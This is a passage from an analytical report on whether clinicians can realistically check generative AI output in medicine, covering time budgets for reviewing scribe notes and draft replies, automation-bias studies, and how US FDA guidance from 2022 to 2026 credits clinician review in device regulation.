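The experiments on detection also can't show whether years of AI use had changed the physicians, because Biro's simulation and the CORA study tested each one over a short period. Even a fall in detection over time could mean either that clinicians had lost their skill or that they had kept it and stopped using it. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to test the same clinicians repeatedly without the software. If their unaided work stayed as good while they caught fewer of the software's errors, the cause would be growing deference, and retraining them in the underlying skill would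 not fix it.

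## Is there time to check properly?

Even a skilled and attentive clinician needs time to compare a draft with what happened. Makers sell generative clinical software largely on the time it saves, but their case for its safety depends on clinicians taking time to check the output. *NEJM AI Trial Reports Efficiency Gains for Physicians* (2025), a press release from the scribe maker Nabla, promotes a randomised trial of Nabla's product and Microsoft's DAX Copilot. Physicians who used the scribes reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally", and the trial paper, *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), concludes that these require ongoing vigilance.

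The two claims are compatible if a draft saves more time than a careful check takes. That depends on how long the notes are, how fast clinicians read and how many patients they see.

### A budget for checking notes

Most of the figures in this rough estimate of checking time come from the Hawaii pilot. Frequent users of the scribe had notes averaging 6,121 characters, or about 1,000 words. They spent an average of 5.63 minutes in notes per appointment, according to Harvey and colleagues. The estimate is for a doctor who sees 20 patients a day and reads every note once. The reading speeds below are assumptions, ranging from skimming to reading slowly enough to compare each line with memory.

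| Reading speed | Time to read one note | Time to read 20 notes | Left from 5.63 minutes per note |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 words a minute | 2.6 minutes | 51 minutes | 3.1 minutes |
| 240 words a minute | 4.3 minutes | 85 minutes | 1.4 minutes |
| 150 words a minute | 6.8 minutes | 136 minutes | None |

At 240 words a minute, a single reading takes three quarters of the available time. The clinician has the remaining 1.4 minutes to make corrections, add anything the scribe could not have heard and do any checking against the transcript.

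The budget may be too pessimistic, because notes often include medication lists and test results that the scribe did not write. If the scribe drafted only half the text, reading that half at 240 words a minute would take about two minutes. A doctor can also read the doses closely and skim the rest. But checking a note also requires the doctor to remember what it leaves out. A proper check seems possible in the time available, but only if the doctor does little else with the note.

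### How much time scribes save

Frequent users in Hawaii spent 7.14 minutes in notes per appointment before the pilot, so the scribe saved them about 91 seconds. Other studies have found similar or smaller savings. *Ambient Listening in Clinical Practice* (2025) compared records from before and after a pilot, and *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* compared emergency visits with and without a scribe. For *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* (2026), Tan, Rafi and colleagues sent observers into the consulting room in Singapore to time nine experienced users.

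| Study | Seconds of documentation without a scribe | Seconds with a scribe | Seconds saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvey and colleagues | 428 | 338 | 91 |
| *Ambient Listening in Clinical Practice* | 395 | 327 | 68 |
| Tan and colleagues | 318 | 270 | 48 |
| *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* | 254 | 173 | 81 |

These times already include whatever checking the clinicians did, so the time saved doesn't mean that anyone skipped it. But a little more checking would cancel the gain. In Hawaii, it would have taken another minute and a half per note. Notes there also grew by 7%, and in *Ambient Listening in Clinical Practice* they grew by about 559 characters, which would take more than 20 seconds to read at 240 words a minute.

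The largest comparison, *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, April 2026), covers 8,581 clinicians at five American academic centres, 1,809 of whom had access to a scribe. Access was associated with 16 fewer minutes of documentation per eight hours of scheduled patient care, or 48 seconds per patient for a doctor who sees 20 patients in that time. Clinicians who used the scribe in at least half of their visits saved 27 minutes, or about 80 seconds per patient. Clinicians with access also saw about one more patient every two weeks, so they may have spent some of the saved time on extra visits.

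The time savings in randomised trials are modest. In the trial that Nabla promotes, time in notes fell by 9.5% with Nabla's scribe compared with usual care, and did not change significantly with DAX. Physicians used the scribes in only about a third of visits, which would have diluted any effect. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports a saving of 0.36 hours (about 22 minutes) a day in another trial.

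A much larger figure comes from a simulation in Toronto, where nine family doctors saw members of the research team playing patients. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* (Murray, Ha and colleagues, 2026) reports that scribes cut documentation time by 69%, but this counts only typing, handwriting and pasting, not reading the draft. The time from the end of the visit to the finished note rose from 155 to 209 seconds, though this could be due to chance (P = 0.06). Scrolling rose from 10 to 40 seconds.

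The Toronto doctors were told to review each draft, and cameras recorded them doing it. With the scribe, they no longer typed during the visit but had a note to review afterwards. Of the 209 seconds, they spent about 99 typing and 29 waiting for the draft, which leaves roughly 80 for everything else. In an ordinary clinic, that review would compete for time with the next patient's appointment.

If clinicians verify everything, the time saving can disappear even when the drafts are good. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed 24 AI-drafted reports and estimated that they changed about 8% of the content. They reported no significant time saving, because they remained responsible for the reports and still had to check the rest.

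Clinicians may also feel that they save more time than they do. Before the Hawaii pilot, 25 of 79 clinicians said they spent at least eight hours a week on records outside clinic hours, and afterwards only six did. In the software's logs, after-hours work among frequent users fell by less than four minutes a day, a change that was not statistically significant. Harvey and colleagues suggest that the scribe mainly relieves mental effort, but nobody has measured whether some of that effort used to go into getting the facts right.

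### When a draft is extra work

A clinician can answer many patient messages in a sentence or two, so checking a long draft may take longer than writing the reply. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, an early study of 122 physicians at UC San Diego Health, found that physicians with access to drafts spent longer reading messages and no less time replying.

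*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) used audit logs to follow 75 health professionals at a large New York health system from October 2023 to August 2024. The professionals used 19.4% of the drafts. Changing the instructions to the model raised use from 12% to 20%. The software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that received no response, so clinicians had more text to look at even when no reply was needed.

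The time between a message and its reply fell by 6.76%, although clinicians took slightly more steps in their inboxes. A shorter wait is useful to patients, but it doesn't show that clinicians spent less time working. The study also doesn't show how much of the extra text anyone read. A clinician who can see that no reply is needed may ignore the draft and lose almost no time.

In July 2026 Dartmouth announced a study of 146,000 conversations between patients and clinicians, and warned that physicians may spend more time editing AI drafts than they would spend writing replies. The study did not measure editing time. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, used about 144,000 of the conversations as training data and took their test messages from the rest. They compared AI drafts with replies clinicians had written independently. No clinician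 used the drafts to answer live messages.

Seegmiller and colleagues score a draft by combining how much of the clinician's reply it already contained with how much of the draft the clinician could keep. On 100 partly synthetic messages, the best model scored 0.26 out of 1, which they interpret as a 26% reduction in editing. On 300 real messages, small models they had adapted to the task scored about 0.14.

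The conclusion about time is an inference from these scores. Tim Burdick, the family doctor on the team, thinks editing 75% of a message may take longer than writing it, and guesses the edited share must fall below 30% before drafts help much. He also says colleagues save about a quarter of their time on shorter messages. The team plans to measure actual editing time.

A low score doesn't mean a draft is wrong, either. When the researchers treated one clinician's reply as a draft for another, it scored 0.24. Clinicians answer the same message differently, and a busy clinician can save time by accepting a reasonable reply they would not have written.

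This becomes dangerous when the draft leaves out something important. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while the small models did so in 2% before adaptation. In one case, a 32-year-old woman taking a reflux drug had constant nausea. The AI suggested that the drug might require a change in diet, while a physician asked whether she could be pregnant. Someone skimming the AI's draft could easily approve it, because nothing in it looks wrong.

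### Errors under a countdown

Reviewers miss errors even when they have plenty of time. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested how much worse 28 pathology experts did when they were rushed. Each expert estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. They had a ten-second countdown for half of the images in each round.

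An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, a threshold for one kind of DNA test. In 38 of the 560 AI-assisted estimates (7%), an expert who had been right when working alone gave a wrong answer after seeing a wrong AI estimate. This happened equally often with and without the countdown, in 19 of 280 estimates each. But the wrong answers were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown, compared with 19.4 without it.

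Neither result is secure, because each condition had only 19 cases. If the cases are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in error size runs from about 4 points smaller under pressure to 21 points larger. The countdown could also have raised or lowered the 7% rate by about four percentage points without the study detecting it. Some of the 38 changes may reflect inconsistency between two readings of the same image, which cannot be ruled out because no group read the images a second time without AI.

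There is better evidence that experts relied more on the AI when rushed. On average, they moved 54% of the way from their first estimate towards the AI's under the countdown and 48% without it, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. This did not necessarily make them less accurate overall. Their average error with AI was 12.2 points under the countdown and 11.7 without it, and the difference was not statistically significant.

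Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists usually feel rushed because they have many cases, not because each case is timed. The task in the experiment was also much simpler than checking a note. The experiment supports the FDA guidance's concern about time-critical decisions, but it can't show how many more errors a doctor would miss at the end of a full clinic.

### What logs of editing and signing can show

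Software could record how long a draft stays open before the clinician signs it, but published studies usually report total time in notes. *For the record*, a review of scribes in dentistry and other healthcare, found that few studies measure editing burden. It cites simulations in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft.

Measuring how long a note stays open would be most useful for finding notes that nobody could have read. If a clinician signs a 1,000-word note five seconds after opening it, and has not seen the draft anywhere else, they can't have checked it. A time of 20 minutes is harder to interpret, because clinicians may leave a note open while they do something else. Tan and colleagues sent observers partly for this reason.

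Evidence is mixed on whether clinicians edit less over months of use. Some groups keep spending about as long on edits, while others accept more of the text unchanged as they gain experience. Editing also varied widely among the 207 clinicians in *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation*, of whom 28 edited heavily and four left every section essentially unchanged. Specialty did not significantly explain the differences.

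Clinicians who edit drafts often are not necessarily checking them carefully. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, examined 713 edited passages from 200 notes and found that most changes concerned clinical content such as tests, symptoms and medication. For example, one clinician corrected "Keppra one pump" to "Keppra 500 mg". Other edits only added detail, such as "at night" after "cramping".

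When the same team interviewed 30 clinicians for *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, 17 mentioned protecting the accuracy of the record. More mentioned coding and legal requirements (25) or making notes more professional and quicker to review (26). A doctor who changes "it's not lupus" to "low suspicion for lupus" may be guarding against a lawsuit as well as describing the evidence more accurately.

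Edits that a doctor considers important may not improve the result. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), primary care physicians reviewed notes and patient messages from a diagnostic chatbot and from human clinicians. The reviewers saw a clinically significant reason to edit in 40% of instances. Independent evaluators compared the edited and unedited versions and found no significant improvement in measures such as how appropriate the diagnoses and management plans were.

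Even a log that counted only genuine corrections would be ambiguous. Suppose that 10% of a scribe's drafts contain one error each and that clinicians correct 60% of these errors. A year later, the share of notes with a correction has fallen from 6% to 3%. Either of the following changes would explain the fall.

| | At the start | A year later, if the drafts improved | A year later, if checking got worse |
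|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts with an error | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Detection rate | 60% | 60% | 30% |
| Notes with a correction | 6% | 3% | 3% |
| Notes with an escaped error | 4% | 2% | 7% |

If the drafts improved, half as many errors reach the record as before, but if clinicians became less careful, nearly twice as many do. A manufacturer can't tell from the corrections which has happened unless it also knows how many errors the drafts contained.

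## Can clinician review keep software outside US device law?

In the United States, a manufacturer can sometimes keep clinical decision support software outside device law without measuring how many errors clinicians catch. One of the legal conditions refers to independent review by a health professional, so clinician review is a stronger argument for exemption there than in Britain. But the condition requires only that the software be intended to enable this review, not that clinicians actually carry it out.

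### The four criteria

In 2013 the FDA worked with regulators abroad to define stand-alone software as a kind of medical device. The software industry feared broad regulation and pressed Congress to clarify the law, according to *The Challenge of Regulating Clinical Decision Support Software After 21st Century Cures* (2018). Congress responded in December 2016 with the 21st Century Cures Act, which removes several kinds of software from the legal definition of a device, including decision support software that meets four criteria. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets those criteria.

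| Criterion | What the law requires | A product that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Type of data | The software does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or signals and patterns from equipment that measures the body | Software that measures a nodule on a scan |
| 2. Medical information | It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline | Software that works on a raw heart tracing instead of a doctor's report of it |
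| 3. Recommendations to professionals | It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional | An insulin calculator for patients |
| 4. Reviewable basis | It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on it | A list of follow-up options after a mammogram that hides which facts influenced it |

Decision support software that fails any of the four criteria is a device, even if a clinician reviews its output. The FDA's first example of a device is software that turns a patient's scans into a radiotherapy plan "for review by" a health professional. It is a device because it analyses images, however carefully somebody reviews the plan. Software that drafts a radiology report from a scan is a device for the same reason. This is odd if the aim is to exempt software whose errors clinicians can catch, because radiologists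 can check the draft against the image.

Software that meets all four criteria can still fall under device law. The government can bring a product back under that law if it finds, after a public comment period, that the software would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. The exemption also never covers software that belongs in Class III, the highest US risk class.

### What the fourth criterion asks for

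Under the law, the software must be intended to enable a professional "to independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that "it is not the intent" that the professional rely primarily on any of them. This requirement does not depend on whether professionals carry out the review, how long they spend on it or how many wrong recommendations they catch.

The FDA's guidance recommends a set of disclosures for meeting the criterion. The software or its labelling should state the product's purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for. Developers should identify the software's inputs and describe in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm, including the data they used and the results of clinical studies. The output should show relevant facts about the patient and flag anything missing or unexpected. Developers may take another approach if it also makes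 independent review possible.

In one FDA example, software that lists treatment options for a patient with end-stage kidney disease passes because it names the guidelines it applies, shows how the patient's details match them and indicates whether any expected information was missing from the record. Another example, a product that ranks depression treatments using a database of clinical studies, fails because the clinician can't open the full study reports or see which studies best match the patient, and because the software omits considerations such as the warnings on a drug's label.

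If the developer of the depression software supplied all this, it would resolve the FDA's objections, even if no clinician ever opened a study report. But the original version would still be a device, however carefully a psychiatrist checked its recommendations against her own knowledge.

The FDA comes closest to asking for evidence about clinicians when it says in the guidance that developers may "in some cases" need usability testing to find out whether their design meets the criterion. Such a test could show that doctors can find and understand the guideline, but the FDA sets no detection rate for them to reach.

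The FDA also assumes that professionals using the products that pass have enough time. In the kidney example, the professional "is expected to have sufficient time and training" to understand the guidelines. The FDA excludes urgent decisions because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for them, but it attributes the shortage of time to the medical decision and not to the clinic. Choosing a blood pressure drug is rarely urgent, but a doctor with 20 patients to see may still have only a minute or two to check the recommendation, and would not read the full report of a clinical trial.

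### From the 2022 guidance to January 2026

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022) was stricter. Software that gave one specific diagnosis or treatment failed the third criterion, because the agency thought it directed the clinician's judgement instead of supporting it. A risk score for a particular disease failed for the same reason, and so did any software for time-critical decisions. The FDA based much of this on automation bias, arguing that users who see a single answer instead of a list are more likely to accept it without considering other information.

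Developers objected to the guidance. An industry group, the CDS Coalition, petitioned the FDA in February 2023 to rescind it, and the agency refused in January 2025, according to National Law Review's *Stranger Things* (2026). On January 6, 2026, the FDA issued a new version that loosened some of the positions it had defended, without first seeking public comment. Its commissioner, Marty Makary, said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". The FDA replaced that version with a corrected one on January 29.

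| | 2022 guidance | Guidance of January 29, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One specific recommendation | Fails the third criterion | Still fails, but the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
| Risk score | Fails the third criterion | The same policy can cover it |
| Time-critical decisions | Fail the third and fourth criteria | Fail the fourth criterion |
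| Automation bias | Discussed under the third criterion | Discussed under the fourth criterion |
| Description of the algorithm | A summary of its logic or methods | A summary of the general approach, which could include the logic or methods |

For software that gives a single recommendation, the FDA has changed only its enforcement policy. It still reads the third criterion as excluding a specific output, but promises not to enforce the rules. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that the agency can withdraw this promise if it sees a need. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Cooley, overstates the change when it says that such software can now count as non-device decision support.

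Developers also have to work out when the promise applies. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA does not explain how to decide whether only one option is clinically appropriate. With generative software, the model may determine this for each patient. One of the FDA's examples is software that usually lists several possible diagnoses but may give just one when the alternatives are highly improbable. If the model wrongly rates the alternatives as highly improbable, the doctor sees only one diagnosis when a list would have helped.

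*Stranger Things* suggests that the FDA changed its mind because a clinician must still review a single answer, so receiving one does not automatically compromise the clinician's judgement. Manufacturers make the same argument, which assumes that the review is good enough. Physicians in the Pakistani trial were also free to reject the AI's recommendations, but planted errors still lowered their scores.

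The FDA changed its reasoning on time-critical software but reached the same result. The January 6 version dropped most references to time-critical decisions from the discussion of the third criterion. Two days later, National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) noted that at least one remained and suggested it might be an oversight. In its note on the January 29 version, the FDA said it had deleted a reference to time-critical decision-making to match the earlier update.

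Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* (2026) says that these deletions do not let urgent software escape device law, contrary to what many readers concluded, and the guidance text supports this. Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions still does not meet the FDA's fourth criterion, and the agency's examples of devices still include sepsis alerts and stroke triage. The FDA gives no general definition of "time-critical", but one pair of examples offers a hint. It does not intend to regulate software that estimates a patient's risk of future heart trouble from ordinary measurements, but it does if the software predicts an event in the next 24 hours.

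The FDA moved its discussion of automation bias from the third criterion to the fourth. Cooley reports this change, as do Gonzalez and Newberger. In the January 29 text, the agency defines automation bias under the fourth criterion in the same words as in 2022, and says it will consider both the level of automation and the urgency of the decision when judging whether a professional can review the basis independently. Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) says that the FDA removed the discussion, and that software can therefore do more without becoming a device, but the FDA removed it only from the third criterion.

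In its 2022 guidance, the FDA said that automation bias may be more likely when software offers one answer instead of a list. The current guidance drops this statement, which would be in tension with the new policy on single recommendations. It still warns that clinicians over-rely on software when they are in a hurry.

Cooley has a different complaint, that the FDA supports its concern about automation bias only with a 2004 paper from an aerospace conference. This is a fair criticism of the footnote, but it gives little reason to doubt the concern, because the mammography experiment and the Pakistani trial have since found the same tendency in clinicians.

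### A scribe that only records

Scribe software that records a visit and recommends nothing has little need for the decision support exemption. The Cures Act separately excludes software that provides administrative support to a health care facility and software that serves as electronic patient records. The FDA's *Changes to Existing Medical Software Policies Resulting from Section 3060* (2019) includes, among its examples of software that is not a device, an app that records a clinician's conversation with a patient and sends it to the patient afterwards.

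Software that turns the conversation into a clinical note is harder to classify. The administrative exclusion mentions billing, appointment schedules and similar tasks, but not clinical notes. The records exclusion covers software that transfers, stores, converts or displays the equivalent of a paper chart, unless it is meant to interpret or analyse records for diagnosis or treatment. Software that produces a plain transcript fits this description fairly well. A generative scribe also chooses what to include and rewords it, so it is arguable whether it is only converting a format.

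Covington reports that the FDA has previously treated software that facilitates clinical documentation as administrative support, though the agency's position on the full range of documentation tools remains unclear. The FDA's *Report on Risks and Benefits to Health of Non-Device Software Functions* (2024) discusses AI-drafted replies to patients' messages under administrative support, but it warns against treating a product's inclusion in the report as a ruling that it has no device functions.

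The records exclusion requires that health professionals, or people working under their supervision, "created, stored, transferred, or reviewed" the records. Because the list uses "or", a note that a doctor stored without reading could meet this requirement. The FDA's 2019 guidance at one point shortens the list to "reviewed", but the law does not. The records must also be part of certified health software, though the FDA has chosen not to enforce this condition when the software meets the other conditions.

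A scribe that only documents the visit is therefore probably outside device law because of its purpose. The doctor's signature adds little to the legal argument, much as in Britain.

### A summary that proposes a diagnosis

A summary that only condenses the patient's record raises few difficulties, because the FDA lists patient summaries such as discharge papers among the functions that meet the third criterion. If the software proposes a diagnosis, the rest of the decision support rules also apply.

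The 2026 guidance includes an example close to this product. The software takes a radiologist's written findings and drafts a summary for the report, including a specific diagnosis based on clinical guidelines. A health professional should review, revise and finalise the draft. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against such software if it meets the other criteria.

The product's description here includes clinician review, and Covington reads this as a condition of the FDA's leniency. The condition concerns how the developer intends people to use the software, and the guidance does not ask the developer to show that they use it that way. Even with clinician review, the same software becomes a device if it analyses the image itself, or if it bases the diagnosis on information that nobody can verify as coming from "well-understood and accepted sources".

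The FDA's accepted sources include peer-reviewed studies, clinical guidelines and medical textbooks. There is a reasonable case for keeping a model outside device law if it retrieves a named guideline and applies it to the patient's findings. If a model instead proposes a diagnosis from patterns it learned in training, there may be no source to cite, even when the diagnosis is right.

Whether software meets the first criterion also depends on the data in the record. A single blood pressure reading counts as medical information, but the FDA treats hourly readings of oxygen and heart rate as a pattern, and software that analyzes a pattern fails the criterion. A hospital summary that used those readings to warn that a patient was deteriorating would be a device, even if the readings and the warning appeared as ordinary text.

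A company can combine these products, for example by adding suggested diagnoses to a scribe. US law treats each function separately, so the diagnostic feature can be a device even if the note-writing feature is not. The FDA's *Multiple Function Device Products* (2020) describes how the agency assesses such combined products.

### A chatbot that recommends treatment

The decision support exemption covers only recommendations to health professionals, so a chatbot that recommends treatment to patients can't use it. A chatbot for doctors might qualify, but only if it works from written information, offers options for decisions that are not urgent, and shows the guideline and the patient's details behind each option.

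It will be difficult to keep an open-ended chatbot within those limits. A doctor can ask the same chatbot about chronic back pain and then about a patient who may have sepsis. Some doctors will upload a heart tracing if the software accepts it. The developer can state that the product is not for emergencies or images, and intended use matters a lot, but the statement would be more convincing if the chatbot also declined such requests.

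The FDA has not dealt with this product directly. Its guidance mentions AI only once, in a list of methods that a developer might describe to users, alongside expert panels and statistical modelling. So using AI does not in itself disqualify a product. Covington, which describes the guidance as silent on AI, says that it leaves open how the agency will regulate chatbots for clinicians.

### Can a clinician review the basis of a language model's answer?

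Older decision support software often applied written rules. If it recommended a drug because a guideline advised it for patients with a certain diagnosis and kidney function, that rule both produced the recommendation and justified it. A language model generates its explanation the same way it generates its answer, so the explanation may justify the answer without describing what led to it.

In Everett's trial, the AI tended to repeat diagnoses that physicians had given it along with the case. If it had explained its list by citing only the patient's symptoms, a physician could have checked every symptom without learning that their own diagnosis had probably influenced the list.

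Whether a language model can meet the fourth criterion therefore depends on what "basis" means. If it means whatever caused the output, a doctor has no practical way to review it. If it means the evidence that supports the recommendation, a doctor can open the guideline, check that it applies to this patient and judge the recommendation without knowing how the model produced it.

The FDA's guidance mostly fits the second meaning. The FDA asks for plain-language background on the underlying sources "regardless of the complexity of the software", and for a summary of the general approach. It does not require a faithful account of the computation. But some passages come closer to the first meaning. The mammogram software fails partly because clinicians can't find out "the key variables that influenced the recommendations". A language model can easily produce a list of key variables, and the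 FDA does not say how a developer would show that those variables really influenced the output.

Industry lawyers generally welcome the looser wording. Gonzalez and Newberger considered the disclosures expected in 2022 virtually impossible to make, and think a more general description will help companies with complex or proprietary algorithms. *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* also reports that the looser wording offers more ways to comply. It notes that Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, was among those worried that the 2022 policy would limit valuable uses of generative AI, because developers might hold back their products' capabilities to avoid regulation. Faegre Drinker (2026) is more cautious, warning that the more a product is a "black box" to clinicians, the greater the risk that the FDA will call it a device.

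Reading "basis" as supporting evidence is more workable, but it protects patients less than it seems to. A chatbot might recommend a drug and cite a guideline that does recommend it for the patient's condition, but overlook a kidney problem that makes the drug dangerous. If the chatbot's explanation doesn't mention kidneys, a doctor who reviews the stated basis will find it sound and may approve the wrong drug. Real sources can also mislead. In the CORA study, physicians judged that a passage supported a wrong answer.

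Gonzalez and Newberger find the old rules too conservative in places, but they also ask whether the FDA has to some extent put innovation ahead of patient safety. They are concerned about software that gives doctors risk scores or likely diagnoses without proper validation. A developer could address this concern by testing whether doctors who see the stated basis for a recommendation reject it when it is wrong, but the exemption doesn't require such a test.

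The FDA may also be slow to learn of any harm. In its 2024 report, the agency found more benefits than risks from software outside device law, but acknowledged that it may have undercounted adverse events because nobody is required to report them for such software.

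## What credit does the FDA give supervision once software is a device?

When clinical software is a device, the FDA decides how much evidence to require before the software goes on sale, and a supervising clinician may affect that decision. *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, an FDA discussion paper of August 18, 2026, gives the fullest account of the agency's thinking on generative products.

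The FDA's discussion paper has no legal force. The agency states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, proposes no policy change and does not describe the evidence the agency will expect. The paper also leaves open whether the FDA has the legal authority to carry out the ideas it discusses. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that patients, providers and companies sent hundreds of comments. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups want the FDA to make developers responsible for the products' safety. Formal policy may take months or years, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019, and the main guidance followed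 years later.

### What the software does and what a mistake could cause

The FDA suggests rating each function of a product on two axes. The first axis is what the function does, and it has four levels. Three of the examples below are the FDA's own, as reported in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a detailed account by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics. The example of supervised action is an illustration added here.

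| What the function does | Example |
|---|---|
| Informs | Gives a cardiovascular risk score |
| Directs | Urges a patient to seek emergency care |
| Acts under a clinician's supervision | Prepares a prescription that a clinician must approve |
| Acts alone | Prescribes antibiotics for a confirmed strep infection |

The second axis is the severity of the consequences of relying on a wrong output, which runs from limited to severe. Advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low, while advice on adjusting a long-acting insulin dose ranks high, even though the software only provides information in both cases.

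In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) compares the two axes to the probability and severity of harm in ISO 14971. In her view, more autonomy means less oversight, which makes a wrong output more likely to cause harm.

### The same function with and without supervision

The FDA's examples of software acting alone include prescribing antibiotics for strep and starting a set of orders for a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke. Either could also be supervised, with the order taking effect only after a clinician approves it.

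| Function | Position on the first axis | Consequence of a wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| Strep antibiotics, clinician approves | Acts under supervision | Lower |
| Strep antibiotics, no approval | Acts alone | Lower |
| Clot-dissolving drug, clinician approves | Acts under supervision | Higher |
| Clot-dissolving drug, no approval | Acts alone | Higher |

Supervision lowers each function by one level on the first axis and doesn't change its level on the second. This is consistent with the earlier point that review makes harm less likely but not less severe.

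However, the grid gives credit for having supervision, regardless of how well it works. The software's position is the same whether doctors catch 30% or 90% of the wrong prescriptions.

It is also unclear what counts as supervision. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) describes software that acts "with varying degrees of human oversight". That could include both a doctor who approves every order and one who can only step in. The distinction matters more for agentic systems, which carry out several steps by themselves, because a clinician who approves only the last step may never see an earlier mistake. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA asks whether such systems need extra evaluation because they offer fewer opportunities for human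 review.

The first axis does reflect how people review in one respect. It ranks software that prepares a prescription for a doctor's approval higher than software that tells the doctor which antibiotic to prescribe, although the doctor makes the decision in both cases. A doctor who writes the prescription has to enter the drug and the dose, but may be able to approve a finished one with a single click. Ranking supervised action higher makes sense if doctors think less when they approve a prescription than when they write one.

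A manufacturer can't yet tell how much moving down a level would reduce its regulatory burden. Covington points out that the FDA doesn't say how much testing each part of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to the existing device classes. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce worries in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that small differences in placement could lead to very different regulatory burdens. Manufacturers would then have a reason to design products to get a lower placement rather than to reduce risk. For example, adding an approval button might move a product down a level even if nobody reads what they approve.

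### Disclaimers and people who cannot check

Hall Render and Innolitics both report that adding a disclaimer such as "talk to your doctor" doesn't necessarily make an output less directive in the FDA's view. The FDA looks at the output's substance and considers it more directive the more specific, personal or focused on action it is, even if it avoids words such as "should" and "recommend".

Suppose an app tells a patient to raise her insulin from 20 units to 24 and to talk to her doctor. She can act on that number tonight. If the app held the message until the doctor approved it, she would have nothing to act on before then. The same reasoning seems to apply to a draft labeled "for clinician review", since the label doesn't make anybody review it.

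A chatbot's answers can also become more directive as a conversation continues. According to Innolitics, the FDA would judge a chatbot by the realistic course of a conversation, which may start with general facts about diabetes and end with a recommended dose. A manufacturer that tested only first answers would miss the more directive answers that come later.

Functions for patients may rank higher on the second axis because patients are less able to recognise a wrong output. This implies some credit for review by clinicians, who presumably can recognise one. But the FDA also asks how to treat tools used by generalists rather than specialists, and measurements that no user can check independently. A family doctor's ability to recognise a wrong skin diagnosis may be closer to a patient's than to a dermatologist's.

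The ability to check an output affects how likely harm is, so it would fit better on the first axis than on the second. The Chamber proposes mixing the two further by having the consequence rating reflect whether a person reviews the output before clinical action is taken, and how qualified that person is. For the strep prescription, this would count the same doctor twice, since the doctor's approval has already moved the software from acting alone to acting under supervision.

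The Chamber has a better case for software that only gives information, because the first axis has no supervised version of such software. The Chamber contrasts a tool that collects points for a patient to raise at a future appointment with one that recommends changing a drug immediately. The first leaves time for a clinician to correct a mistake, so it would be odd to treat the two alike just because patients use both. The Chamber accepts that "talk to your doctor" changes nothing, but wants the FDA to explain what would make an output less directive.

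Referring every patient to a clinician is not a safe default. Unnecessary referrals can cause anxiety, needless care and a loss of trust, so the FDA would count them as a harm alongside missed referrals.

### Tests of the software and tests of the reviewer

Before a product goes on sale, the FDA would have the manufacturer assess it somewhat as medical schools and licensing bodies assess doctors. The first stage is benchmarking, a large set of tests outside the clinic. Innolitics lists ten elements, several of which concern the people who use the output. For example, false confidence would count as a safety failure, and the communication tests would cover automation bias. An agentic system would have to stop at human checkpoints before taking an irreversible action.

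Software that is easier to supervise could do better on these tests. According to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, the manufacturer would evaluate the "final user-facing device" as it intends people to use it, not just the underlying model. That is a sensible rule, but the clinician isn't part of the device, so the tests don't measure how well clinicians supervise the software.

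The second stage, clinical confirmation, could take five forms. A manufacturer might test the software on past patients' data, or run it in "shadow" mode, alongside real care but without clinicians seeing its outputs. The manufacturer might also stage consultations with trained actors, have clinicians judge the software's outputs for real cases, or run a prospective study.

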